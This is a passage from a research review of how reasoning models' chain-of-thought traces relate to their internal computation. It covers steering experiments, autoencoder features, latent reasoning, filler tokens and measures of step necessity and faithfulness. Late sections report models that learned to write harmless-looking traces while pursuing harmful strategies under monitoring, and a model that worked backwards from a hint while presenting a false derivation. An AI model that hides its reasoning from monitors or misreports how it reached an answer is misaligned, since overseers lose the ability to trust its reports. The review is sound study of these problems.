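The columns of $W$ are the directions, and $z$ lists how strongly each one is present. The first term penalises an inaccurate description. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, adds up the strengths regardless of sign and pushes most of them to exactly zero. Researchers call each direction in the dictionary a feature and usually name it after the text in which it is strongest, so the name is a hypothesis about what the feature represents.

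To test whether a direction $v$ has any influence, they can add some multiple of it to the activations while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Steering means adding a direction to the model's internal activations and seeing whether the output changes. If it does, the direction affects the output, which a correlation alone can't show. But steering doesn't show what the direction represents. Suppose a direction represents only the word "wait". Adding it makes the model write "wait" more often, and models tend to re-check their work after writing that word, so accuracy might rise even though the direction has nothing to do with checking. A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because a large enough push in almost any direction will spoil a model's output. Good steering experiments therefore include controls, such as random vectors of the same size.

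### Block-stacking under misleading names

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) used these methods on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*. They gave the model puzzles with four blocks and four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. In a disguised version called Mystery BlocksWorld, these actions become "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". The prompt still states all the rules. For example, the model may attack a block only if "province", "planet" and "harmony" hold, which mean, respectively, that nothing is on top of the block, it is on the table and the hand is empty.

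QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but only 33% of the disguised ones. Its score on the disguised puzzles ranged from 5% for gardening terms (plant, harvest, nurture, prune) to 48% for "whisper", "banish", "entangle" and "unmask" across most of the 15 sets of names in the main experiments. Words that belong together seem to be harder to detach from their usual meanings. The model scored higher, at 65%, when the names were random strings, because it recognised the puzzle and translated the strings back into the familiar actions. Kharlapenko and colleagues left that set out of the rest of the analysis.

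The scores depend heavily on wording, as in many of the behavioural tests. To see what happened inside the network, the team collected the activations for each action word at various points in the traces. They averaged these activations and subtracted the mean over all four actions, which leaves what distinguishes one action from the others. They then compared the results across sets of names. For example, picking up a block is called "attack" in one set and "illuminate" in another. If the network represented only the ordinary meanings of these words, the results for the two should have little in common.

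The encodings of corresponding actions grew more alike as the traces went on, levelling off at around 7,000 tokens, typically when QwQ stopped examining single actions and started to build plans from them. Encodings of different actions grew less alike over the same period. The encodings from disguised puzzles also came to resemble those from ordinary ones, so the network seems to represent "pick up" in a puzzle-specific way even when the puzzle uses the usual words.

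This is good evidence that the encodings become less tied to the names, but it is less clear that they represent what the actions do. Activations depend on context, and by 7,000 tokens "attack" and "illuminate" probably appear in similar places in similar sentences, for instance just before the word for stacking. These patterns of use could explain some of the similarity. A word's role in a plan is arguably a large part of what an abstract encoding should capture, but the steering experiments are a better test of whether the model uses such an encoding.

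### How much the encodings help

For these experiments, Kharlapenko and colleagues took encodings from late in successful traces and mixed them into the activations for the action words, and for the words describing the blocks' positions, early in new traces. The mixture was two thirds the original activation and one third the refined encoding, rescaled to its original size. They tried this on 100 new puzzles per set of names. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over 14 sets:

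| Layer | Encodings from the same names | Encodings averaged over all names |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.57 | +1.79 |
| 30 | +0.64 | +1.36 |
| 40 | +0.57 | +1.43 |
| 50 | +0.36 | +0.93 |

With steering, the model solved at most about two more puzzles in every 100. The averaged encodings did better at every layer, as expected if averaging removes what is specific to each set of names. Three of the eight results are significant at the 5% level, but none would be after a standard correction for running eight tests. The largest gain for a single set was 11 points, on the "attack" names, but that figure comes from the best of the four layers for the most responsive set.

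The controls make the results even harder to interpret. Random vectors slightly reduced accuracy at layer 20 but improved it in the earliest layers, perhaps because they disrupted the words' misleading meanings. Encodings assigned to the wrong actions lowered accuracy in the middle layers but raised it in later ones, and the team can't fully explain why. When they replaced the activations for all the actions with a single vector, QwQ still reached reasonable accuracy, presumably because it could recover the missing information from the surrounding text. The opposite experiment, in which they subtracted encodings, supported their account better. Subtracting the refined encodings lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones.

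On this evidence, the abstract encodings probably contribute something to QwQ's answers, but little of its success depends on having them early. The true contribution could be larger, because the steering was crude and its effect had plenty of time to fade over traces of 15,000 to 20,000 tokens.

The team also ran QwQ's base model on the traces that QwQ had written. The base model's encodings converged in much the same way, but slightly more slowly. The base model therefore already had the capacity to adapt the meaning of a word to its context, and reasoning training got the model to write the long text in which this adaptation can happen. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that base models already have directions for other behaviours, such as backtracking, and that training teaches the model when to use them. This fits the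 evidence from repeated attempts that training often makes better use of abilities the base model already has.

### Features for reasoning, or for "Let's break down"

Kharlapenko and colleagues knew which concepts to look for, but many other studies search for features of reasoning in general. They run an autoencoder on reasoning traces and on ordinary text, and pick the features whose activations differ most between the two. But traces also differ from ordinary text in their wording, so this method would also pick a feature for the word "wait".

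Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that autoencoders are particularly likely to pick out such words, because the penalty in the training objective favors a recurring word over a process that can take many forms. In a simplified case where the directions are all at right angles, the penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the size of every strength and sets any smaller strength to zero. Suppose an activation has a strength of 1 in the direction for "wait", and whatever else makes the text reasoning is spread over 100 other directions at about 0.1 each. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the strength for "wait" falls to 0.7 and nearly all the others vanish, although together they made up an equally large part of the activation.

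To test this on real models, Ma and colleagues used 22 combinations of model, layer and set of reasoning texts. In each combination, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from web text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words that activated it most into the web text. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. Counting only large effects, the range was 23% to 66% across the 14 combinations in the main part of the paper.

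They then had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 248 features that had survived. Gemini first guessed what a feature responded to. Then it wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. Text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation, and a paraphrase did if it produced less than 5%. Gemini had up to ten rounds, and no feature passed. Many turned out to respond to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

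This standard is demanding because a feature has to respond to reasoning in any wording and to nothing else, against an opponent that can see what activates it and try again. Features for other abstract concepts might fail too. Ma and colleagues also say that their tests apply to single features, so information about reasoning could still be spread over many. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) provides some evidence that it is. Its autoencoder works on whole steps instead of tokens, and a simple classifier could use the combined features to predict whether a step was correct with an accuracy at least 10% higher than always guessing the more common label. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, but the network does seem to contain more than a record of stock phrases.

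Ma and colleagues also tried steering with the top three features in one model, Gemma-3-12B. These are its percentages on the AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

None of the features improved either score, but the experiment is too small to show much. It tested only one steering strength, twice the highest activation the feature reached on reasoning text, and steering that strongly could disrupt the model whatever the feature represents. Ma and colleagues themselves treat steering as a poor test of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

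### A feature that starts the working

Another study got far larger effects from steering. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for features that differ at the very start of the answer, depending on whether the prompt asks for step-by-step working or only for the result. They then kept the features that improved accuracy when steered. In Llama-3.1-8B, they boosted a single feature at the first token of the answer and did nothing after that. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

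| Condition | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks only for the answer | 24.5% | 17 |
| Same prompt, with steering | 73.3% | 83 |
| Prompt asks for the steps | 79.3% | 234 |

They argue that the feature is not tied to wording. Prompts as different as "Think carefully" and "Explain how you get the answer" also activated it. A prompt to restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore", without calculating anything, activated it even less than a prompt asking for the answer alone. In a different model, Qwen3-4B, suppressing 25 such features throughout the answer cut accuracy from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the answers were just as long.

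The restatement test is a good one because it distinguishes reasoning from the use of reasoning vocabulary. But other results suggest that the feature only starts the reasoning. Its activation peaks early in the answer and then fades. Among answers to the same kind of prompt, it is no stronger in correct answers than in wrong ones. Even its correlation with the type of prompt is only 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. He and colleagues therefore describe it as a sign that the model has entered a "reasoning mode", not as a measure of how well the model reasons.

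Steering also changes how the answer begins. In their example, Llama's most likely first tokens are normally numbers and symbols such as "$", but with steering the most likely token is "Let". Once an answer begins with "Let", the model will probably go on to write out the calculation, which may account for most of the improvement. One could test this by making the model start with "Let" without steering it. If accuracy rose nearly as much as it does with steering, the feature might only make the model begin with a certain kind of word, a possibility Ma and colleagues warn about.

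The two studies' findings are therefore compatible, though their interpretations differ. Ma and colleagues show that features chosen because they are common in reasoning text usually detect its wording. He and colleagues found a feature that doesn't depend on particular words in the prompt and can switch a model from answering at once to working through the problem. They say the feature is linked to "reasoning computation", but a feature can start a computation without representing any of it. The suppression result is better evidence for their view, though removing 25 features at every token may also have damaged the model more generally.

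*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suggests that reasoning and wording may not be sharply separate in some models. Suppressing the most active features in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 consistently disrupted the formatting of formulas and final answers along with the reasoning. With thinking switched on, the suppression made the model write longer text with more remarks about its own thinking but less information.

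### Written steps against latent steps

If a network can build useful representations internally, it may not need to put its steps into words. In latent reasoning, the model uses its last activation for a token directly as the next input, without first turning it into a word. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, explains that the best-known version, Coconut, is meant to let a model keep several lines of reasoning open at once, since an activation can hold more than a single token. Another survey, *The Latent Space* (2026), compares this to exploring all the branches of a search in parallel.

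Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, compared written and latent steps directly. They trained five small models from scratch on 400,000 puzzles made of statements such as "A is B", which together form a network of one-way links. The question names a starting point and two candidates, and the model must say which candidate the links lead to. The right one was three to six links away in training and seven to twelve in the harder test. The models had the same architecture and differed in what came before the answer:

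- The direct model answered at once.
- The chain-of-thought model first wrote out the shortest chain of links, which it had learned from worked examples.
- The pause model processed six identical, meaningless tokens.
- The full latent model took six latent steps and could still look back at the puzzle when it answered.
- The bottleneck model also took six latent steps, but had to answer from those six activations alone.

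Both latent models were nearly perfect on puzzles of the familiar length, and the pause and chain-of-thought models also did well. On longer puzzles, the latent models were clearly the best and the chain-of-thought model was the worst.

Cheng and Zhang traced the chain-of-thought model's failures to a shortcut. Suppose a puzzle says "r is p" and "r is q", and only p leads to the right candidate. Because of how the training puzzles were made, p tended to have fewer links coming in and more going out than q. Cheng and Zhang built matched pairs of puzzles in which this cue pointed to the right step in one and the wrong step in the other. Reversing the cue strongly affected the model's first written step and its final answer. The direct and pause models relied on a different cue, the number of links leading into each candidate. Changing either cue had little effect on the latent models.

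The latent models appeared to have learned a forward search. Such a search starts with the set $F_0 = \{r\}$ and repeatedly follows every link out of the current set:

$$F_{d+1} = \{\, v : u \to v \text{ for some } u \in F_d \,\}$$

A resemblance between activations and these sets would not prove it. Other researchers, as Cheng and Zhang point out, have found similar patterns in models without latent steps, where the patterns didn't always affect the answer. Cheng and Zhang therefore made pairs of puzzles that differed only in two swapped links, which reversed the right answer, and transplanted one latent activation from one puzzle into the other. In the bottleneck model, transplanting an early activation could reverse the answer if the swapped links were near the starting point, but if they were further along, only a later activation did so, as one would expect if each step extends the search.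 The pattern was weaker in the full latent model and absent in the pause model.

The bottleneck model could follow twelve links in six steps, so a single step must sometimes cover more than one link. Taking five or seven steps instead of six made little difference. Cheng and Zhang narrowed the search to 8 of the 20 components that update the latent state. The model gave the same answer as before on about 91% of new long puzzles when only these 8 worked normally, and on about 53%, close to chance, when they were disabled.

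The comparison is somewhat unfair to written reasoning. The chain-of-thought model learned to write only the shortest correct chain, so it had to choose the right first link before exploring any routes, and its examples never showed it backing out of a dead end. This training encourages the model to rely on a cue. A model that wrote down every point it could reach would carry out the forward search in text, and reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning often try several routes. The result therefore doesn't show that written steps are worse than latent ones in general. Cheng and Zhang also caution that small models on an artificial task may be a poor guide to large ones.

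It does show that a model can learn to write valid proofs while choosing its steps by a cue unrelated to whether they lead to the answer. A proof-like trace therefore does not guarantee that the model used an abstract method. QwQ's encodings show that abstract representations can still form while a model reasons, at least in one model on one kind of puzzle. The base model formed similar representations just by reading QwQ's traces, so text can help produce them even in a network that did not write it.

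## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Text can help a network to form abstract representations, but that leaves open whether the steps in a trace produce the answer. People who think they do may have any of four claims in mind:

- Extra tokens before the answer help the model.
- The content of those tokens matters.
- Each written step matters.
- The text reports the process that produced the answer.

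Any of these can be true while the one below it is false. If a model needs extra tokens but would do equally well if they were a row of dots, the tokens help but their content doesn't matter. If it works out that Nadia has 18 rolls left and then checks the sum five times, the content matters but most of the steps don't. Each line of a trace might also lead to the next even though the model chose the first line because of a hint in the prompt that it never mentions. Every step then matters, but the text is not an accurate account of how the model got its answer.

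### What an extra token adds

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed for this token and earlier ones, which limits how many operations the network can do one after another. Suppose a model must work out the final order of five cups from their starting order and a long list of swaps. If it has 40 layers, it has 40 rounds of computation before it must answer, however long the list is. It can use fewer rounds by combining neighbouring swaps in parallel, but it still needs more rounds as the list grows.

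Writing removes this limit because each written token passes a result from the top layer back to the bottom one. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time. With $L$ layers and $T$ written tokens, the longest possible chain of dependent operations grows from about $L$ to about $L \times T$.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Their results concern idealised transformers and depend on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the length of the input, $n$:

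| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most what a highly parallel circuit of fixed depth can solve, such as multiplication or sorting |
| About $\log n$ | Only slightly more |
| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

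Some of these differences depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory. The theorems also describe what a transformer could do with the right parameters, which training may never find. A later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), showed that a network can handle problems like the cups without writing anything if its number of layers grows with $\log n$. Extra layers can therefore provide consecutive operations, as written steps do.

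*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) is the best-known experiment with meaningless tokens. Jacob Pfau, Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers on problems such as whether any three items in a list add up to zero. On longer lists, models that first produced a string of dots did much better than models that had to answer immediately. The network computes activations at every dot, and later tokens can use them. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 groups of three, and no group's sum depends on another's, so the network can spread the checks over the dots.

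However, the next token is known in advance to be a dot, so it can't carry a result back to the bottom layer. Dots add parallel work but no consecutive work, so they shouldn't help with a long list of swaps. Models also don't benefit from them automatically. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that dots helped particularly when training included detailed supervision. They add that "pause" tokens, which a model learns to use as extra working time, have improved results on several other tasks.

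So extra tokens can help regardless of their content. For long chains of dependent steps, the theory does require tokens that carry information from one step to the next, but that information doesn't have to be readable to people. A model could write "blue" to record one order of the cups and "Tuesday" to record another. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is "meaningful in any sense".

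### Mazes with borrowed traces

Kambhampati's laboratory tested whether the content of a trace even has to be about the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest value of

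$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g$ is the number of steps from the start to cell $n$ and $h$ is the distance from there to the goal if there were no walls. The trace records each cell that A* adds to the list or closes, along with both numbers. Since the rules are exact, a program can check whether a trace is a valid run of A* on a given maze. Nobody can do that with DeepSeek-R1's pages of English.

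Some models learned from correct traces followed by the right path. Others got the same mazes and paths, but each trace came from an unrelated maze. The team did this with two kinds of maze, one without loops and one with randomly placed walls. It then tested the models on new mazes of the same kind and on caves carved out by a random walk. These are the percentages they solved:

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Same kind of maze | Caves |
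|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| No loops | Borrowed | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Borrowed | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on borrowed traces did better than the models trained on correct traces, even though they never produced a valid trace alongside a correct path. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths raised the accuracy of the model trained on random walls and correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

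One illegal operation makes a trace invalid, even if the trace runs to thousands of tokens, and the rest of it could still have guided the model to the path. This can't explain the results with borrowed traces, which had nothing to do with the model's problem and couldn't have guided it at any step. A model can evidently learn to benefit from such traces, perhaps by using the tokens as it would use filler dots.

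A model trained on correct traces may still use their content. When Valmeekam and colleagues replaced only some of the training traces with irrelevant ones, accuracy fell at first and recovered as the share of irrelevant traces approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. The drop may also mean that models trained mostly on correct traces relied on them, since a few irrelevant traces should otherwise have done little harm. A more direct test would be to alter such a model's trace while it is solving a maze and see whether the path changes.

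The models were also very small and were trained only on mazes. Their size doesn't fully explain the results, because the team got broadly similar ones when it fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and a companion study found the same pattern in question answering. But in all these experiments the researchers chose the traces and the model learned to imitate them. If every trace in training is irrelevant, the model isn't rewarded for using it. A reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning writes its own traces, and if a line helps it reach the right answer, attempts containing that line will earn more rewards. The maze experiments show that traces can be useful without being meaningful, but they are weak evidence about how often large reasoning models' traces are meaningful.

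### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that calling traces "thinking" is wishful, has little evidence behind it, gives users false confidence and sends researchers in unproductive directions. The paper appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2026.

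In the maze experiments, the length of the trace followed the difficulty of the maze only when the maze resembled those in training, which counts against treating a long trace as a sign of effort. Given 100 grids with no maze, where the path is trivial, a model solved 5 and often kept writing until it ran out of room. Traces can also create false confidence. In the researchers' own study, participants were more likely to accept an answer after seeing a trace or a summary of one, whether or not the answer was correct. The researchers would rather have people check the solution itself.

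They accept that traces improve answers, and suggest thinking of a trace as text the model has learned to add to the prompt because it makes a correct solution more likely. This fits Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval. They also accept that parts of a trace may match what the model is doing, but say that users can't rely on this.

The advice about trust is sound, and the maze results support it well. The argument about reasoning is less convincing. Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether a trace leads to the solution in a logical way, "other than just changing the conditional distribution of the next token". But a correct intermediate result also works by changing that distribution. A model that has written 48 is more likely to write 18 after "48 − 30 =". A step can therefore change the distribution and still lead logically to the solution. To find out whether the model used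 the 48 to get 18, researchers have to change the 48 and see what the model writes next.

### Necessary steps and sufficient steps

A step is necessary if removing or altering it alone changes the answer. It is sufficient if it can lead the model to the answer without sound support from the other steps. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues at Northeastern University and Berkeley measure both. They slightly shift the numbers in a step, cut the trace off after it, make the model answer at once and record the probability of its original final answer. Then they repeat this with the numbers in all the earlier steps shifted too.

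Take the rolls again. The trace says 4 × 12 = 48, then 48 − 30 = 18, then "Check: 18 + 30 = 48, so 18 is right." To test the check, one needs four probabilities that the model answers 18. The figures here are invented:

| Earlier steps | Check as written | Check with altered numbers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Altered to give 19 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The check is hardly necessary, because the model answers 18 without it. But when the earlier steps are wrong, the check often brings the model back to 18, so it is fairly sufficient. The score is the average of the two differences, ignoring their signs:

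$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.02| + |0.50|\right) = 0.26$$

The team calls this the True-Thinking Score. If the check had no effect on the model's answer, both differences would be close to zero. The team counts a step as decorative if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that altering the step changes the probability of the answer by half a percentage point or less on average.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 30% of steps were decorative in Nemotron3-Super-120B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations. When the team deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the rest, accuracy barely fell, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Training another Nemotron model on such shortened traces cut its average on MATH from 732 tokens to 488, with no loss of accuracy. This is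 a reduction of a third, although the figure in the abstract is 66%.

These percentages probably overstate how much of a trace has no effect on the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, point out a weakness in any method that makes the model answer early. If the answer depends on a calculation near the end of a long trace, a model made to answer after an early step will get it wrong whether or not that step was altered. The early step then scores close to zero even if everything later depends on it. Later steps did score higher on average in the Northeastern and Berkeley study.

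Deleting steps doesn't remove this problem. Someone who deletes "4 × 12 = 48" but keeps "48 − 30 = 18" has kept the result of the deleted step. The model can read off the answer without the first line, but it may have needed that line to write the second. The experiment shows that finished traces contain a lot of redundancy, but it doesn't show that half the steps did nothing.

Bogdan and colleagues avoid the difficulty by letting the model continue. They cut a trace just before a sentence and let the model write the rest 100 times, then do the same with the sentence left in. The importance of sentence $S$ is the divergence between the two sets of final answers:

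$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

$A$ is the answer when the sentence $S$ stays in, and $A'$ is the answer when the model writes a different sentence $T$ in its place. The condition $T \not\approx S$ excludes runs in which the replacement means much the same as the original, because those runs give little evidence about whether the sentence mattered. The divergence is zero if the two distributions of answers are identical.

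They applied this to 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences, in which a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 tackled ten hard mathematics problems. Calculations seemed the most important when they made the model answer early, but sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier one mattered more when they let it continue. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The trace starts by assuming that each of the five digits becomes four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. A sentence that proposes converting the number another way can therefore change the answer, while the arithmetic that follows is almost entirely determined by that proposal.

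Twenty traces from one model are a small sample, and the team picked problems that the model solved only 25% to 75% of the time, where a single sentence is most likely to change the result. Still, these traces clearly contain sentences that change the model's answer, which would be hard to say of dots.

### Sixteen models and a doubtful score

Outsiders can't measure these probabilities in most commercial models, so Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, devised a test that needs only the model's answers. They ask a model to think step by step, remove one sentence at a time and see whether the answer changes. They also show it each sentence alone. Necessity (Nec) is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency (Suf) is the share that reproduce it alone. The score is

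$$\text{SLRC} = \text{Nec} \times (1 - \text{Suf})$$

If two of a response's six sentences are necessary and one is sufficient, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. Sufficient sentences lower this score but raise the True-Thinking Score, so a check that is sufficient by itself to reach the answer counts as thinking under the True-Thinking Score and as a sign of decorative reasoning under this one.

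Basu and Chakraborty compared 16 models. These are some of the results for judging whether a film review is positive and for school mathematics:

| Model | Reviews: Nec | Suf | Score | Mathematics: Nec | Suf | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 0.013 | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| Grok-4 with reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 0.000 | 15.7% | 83.1% | 0.027 |
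| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 39.8% | 44.3% | 0.222 | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.869 | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |

The two tests don't firmly support the conclusion that most leading models write decorative reasoning, meaning steps that don't produce the answer, or that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks explains the exceptions. The prompts in both tests repeat the original question, so a model that can judge a short review without any reasoning will give the same answer whichever sentence is missing. A low score then shows that the task was easy for the model, not how the model used its steps when it first answered. The scoring also covered only the steps that models wrote visibly when prompted, not their hidden traces.

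The high scores are stranger. Given a review and one sentence of its own reasoning, o4-mini gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time, though guessing at random between positive and negative would have matched it about half the time. Most likely, o4-mini often returned nothing the software could read as an answer, which would also inflate its necessity if missing answers counted as changed ones. The results are sensitive to such details. On a task about news topics, correcting the software that reads the answers cut Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

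The explanation based on training is also shaky. The 32B version of R1 is a distilled model with no reinforcement learning of its own. Grok-4's developer hasn't disclosed how the model was trained, so Basu and Chakraborty classed it as lacking this training based on its behavior in their tests.

The paper considers whether models might have several independent grounds for an answer, so that removing one makes no difference, but argues that GPT-5.4 would need a thousand such grounds to explain a necessity of 0.1%. Two would be enough, because if either is sufficient for the answer on its own, removing any single sentence won't change it.

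### When the answer stops changing

Other researchers track the model's answer instead of its steps. They interrupt a reasoning trace at intervals, make the model answer each time, and look for the point after which its answer no longer changes. Several call this "commitment", meaning that the answer is stable, not that the model has become responsible for it.

Settling points often come early. In two sets of results from *Concise-9B* (2026), 65% and 67% of the thinking in traces with correct answers came after the settling point. For wrong answers, the figure was 59% in both sets, so a settled answer is not necessarily correct. No one can recognise the settling point with certainty when the model reaches it. In an example from *Settle* (2026), the model would have given the right answer if stopped after 1,235 tokens, but it later changed that answer.

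Whether a model gives the correct answer partway through its reasoning can depend on how it is interrupted. *The Detection–Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) found that models produce 52% to 88% of their tokens after the answer is recoverable from what they have already written. Even after 10% of a trace, a model left to continue freely could reach the correct answer, but in 42% of these cases it failed if it had to answer immediately. Wang and Zhu interpret this as the model knowing the answer before it can say it. But a model that continues freely can work the problem out as it writes. By their standard, before writing a single token, a model would already "know" the answer to any question it can solve. The failures under forced answering could equally mean that the model still had reasoning to do.

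Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, use a more exact measure for questions with two possible answers. At every token they compute how strongly the model favours one over the other:

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

Each probability is the model's chance of continuing with the given answer at that point. The answer counts as settled once $\delta$ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% confidence) and stays on that side until the answer appears. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers is even, with the answer on the last of five lines. On average, the answer appeared after 43 tokens and had settled 17 tokens earlier. Across the main versions of the task, the average gap ranged from 17 to 31 tokens.

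That left about 26 tokens before the answer settled, enough to write out a short sum. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the reasoning is unfaithful. They found that pushing $\delta$ in the other direction didn't reliably change the model's answer, so $\delta$ may indicate the outcome more than cause it.

How early a model settles on an answer seems to depend on the question. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its activations, on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. On easy questions that mostly require recall, the probes could predict the answer long before a second model could by reading the trace. The paper describes the reasoning on difficult, multi-step science questions as genuine. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on seven benchmarks and found that the answer settled internally and appeared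 in the text at the same time on only 61.9% of steps on average.

If a model settles on its answer early in its written steps, much of the later text has no effect on that answer. The text before that point may still contain the whole solution. Even the later text may be useful as a check, since it could have changed the answer if it had found a mistake.

### What a trace leaves out

A trace could contain nothing but useful steps and still misreport how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace states the process that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues divide it into four requirements:

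- Causal relevance: changing a stated step should be able to change the conclusion.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion should come from the stated reasoning and not from something else.
- Completeness: the trace should disclose every factor that was critical to the conclusion.
- Soundness: the steps should meet the standards of correct reasoning.

Soundness fits badly with the other criteria for faithfulness because a trace can faithfully record bad reasoning, as Barez and colleagues partly concede. To be complete, a trace needs to list only the factors that affected the answer, not every operation in the network.

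Experimenters often test completeness by putting a suggested answer in the prompt, selecting the cases where the model adopts it, and checking whether the trace mentions the hint. In one experiment reviewed by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Barez and colleagues also note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Sometimes a trace contains an error that the model corrects without writing the correction down. For a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12, a model might write that the longest side is 16 but then add 13 to the other two, getting the correct perimeter of 30. The 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written calculation.

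Training can make traces less informative. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reward for reinforcement learning depended partly on monitoring the models' traces (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, 2025). The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while carrying out harmful strategies. Someone who read only the traces might have concluded that the training had stopped the misbehaviour.

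Barez and colleagues accept that a model may need to write out its steps to make progress on hard problems, and that an incomplete trace can still reveal bad intentions. But they object to relying on traces without further checks. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it labeled 21.7% as basing a method or safety argument on the assumption that the trace accurately describes what the model does.

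### Inference behind an unfaithful trace

A model may have inferred its answer even if its trace doesn't show how, because an inaccurate trace is compatible with almost any process. Cheng and Zhang's latent models wrote no steps, yet they appeared to search through the links of a puzzle one layer at a time. If such a model had also written a made-up explanation, its search would have been the same.

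In research that Barez and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a rough match, "something near 36" plus "something near 60", and partly by more exact calculation. When asked for its method, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That description was wrong, but the model had still worked out its answer from the two numbers. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 psychology paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson for the point that the explanations people give afterwards may also reveal little about how they reached a conclusion. Few would take this to mean that those people had inferred nothing.

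Barez and colleagues reply that it is fair to ask more of models, because researchers can inspect a network and have good reason to worry about hidden aims. That is a good argument for demanding faithful explanations, but it is irrelevant to whether an unexplained answer came from an inference.

Sometimes, though, an unfaithful trace is evidence that the model didn't make the inference it wrote down. In another of their examples, a model got a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and wrote a derivation ending in 4. An analysis of its activations showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. So the model didn't infer the answer from the problem, although the trace suggests it did. Working out which intermediate value would lead to 4 is a kind of inference, but it doesn't help solve the problem.

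Even a faithful trace doesn't guarantee that the model inferred its answer. A model that writes "I have seen this question before, and the answer is C" may be accurately reporting that it recalled the answer.

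## Self-reflection and the correction of errors

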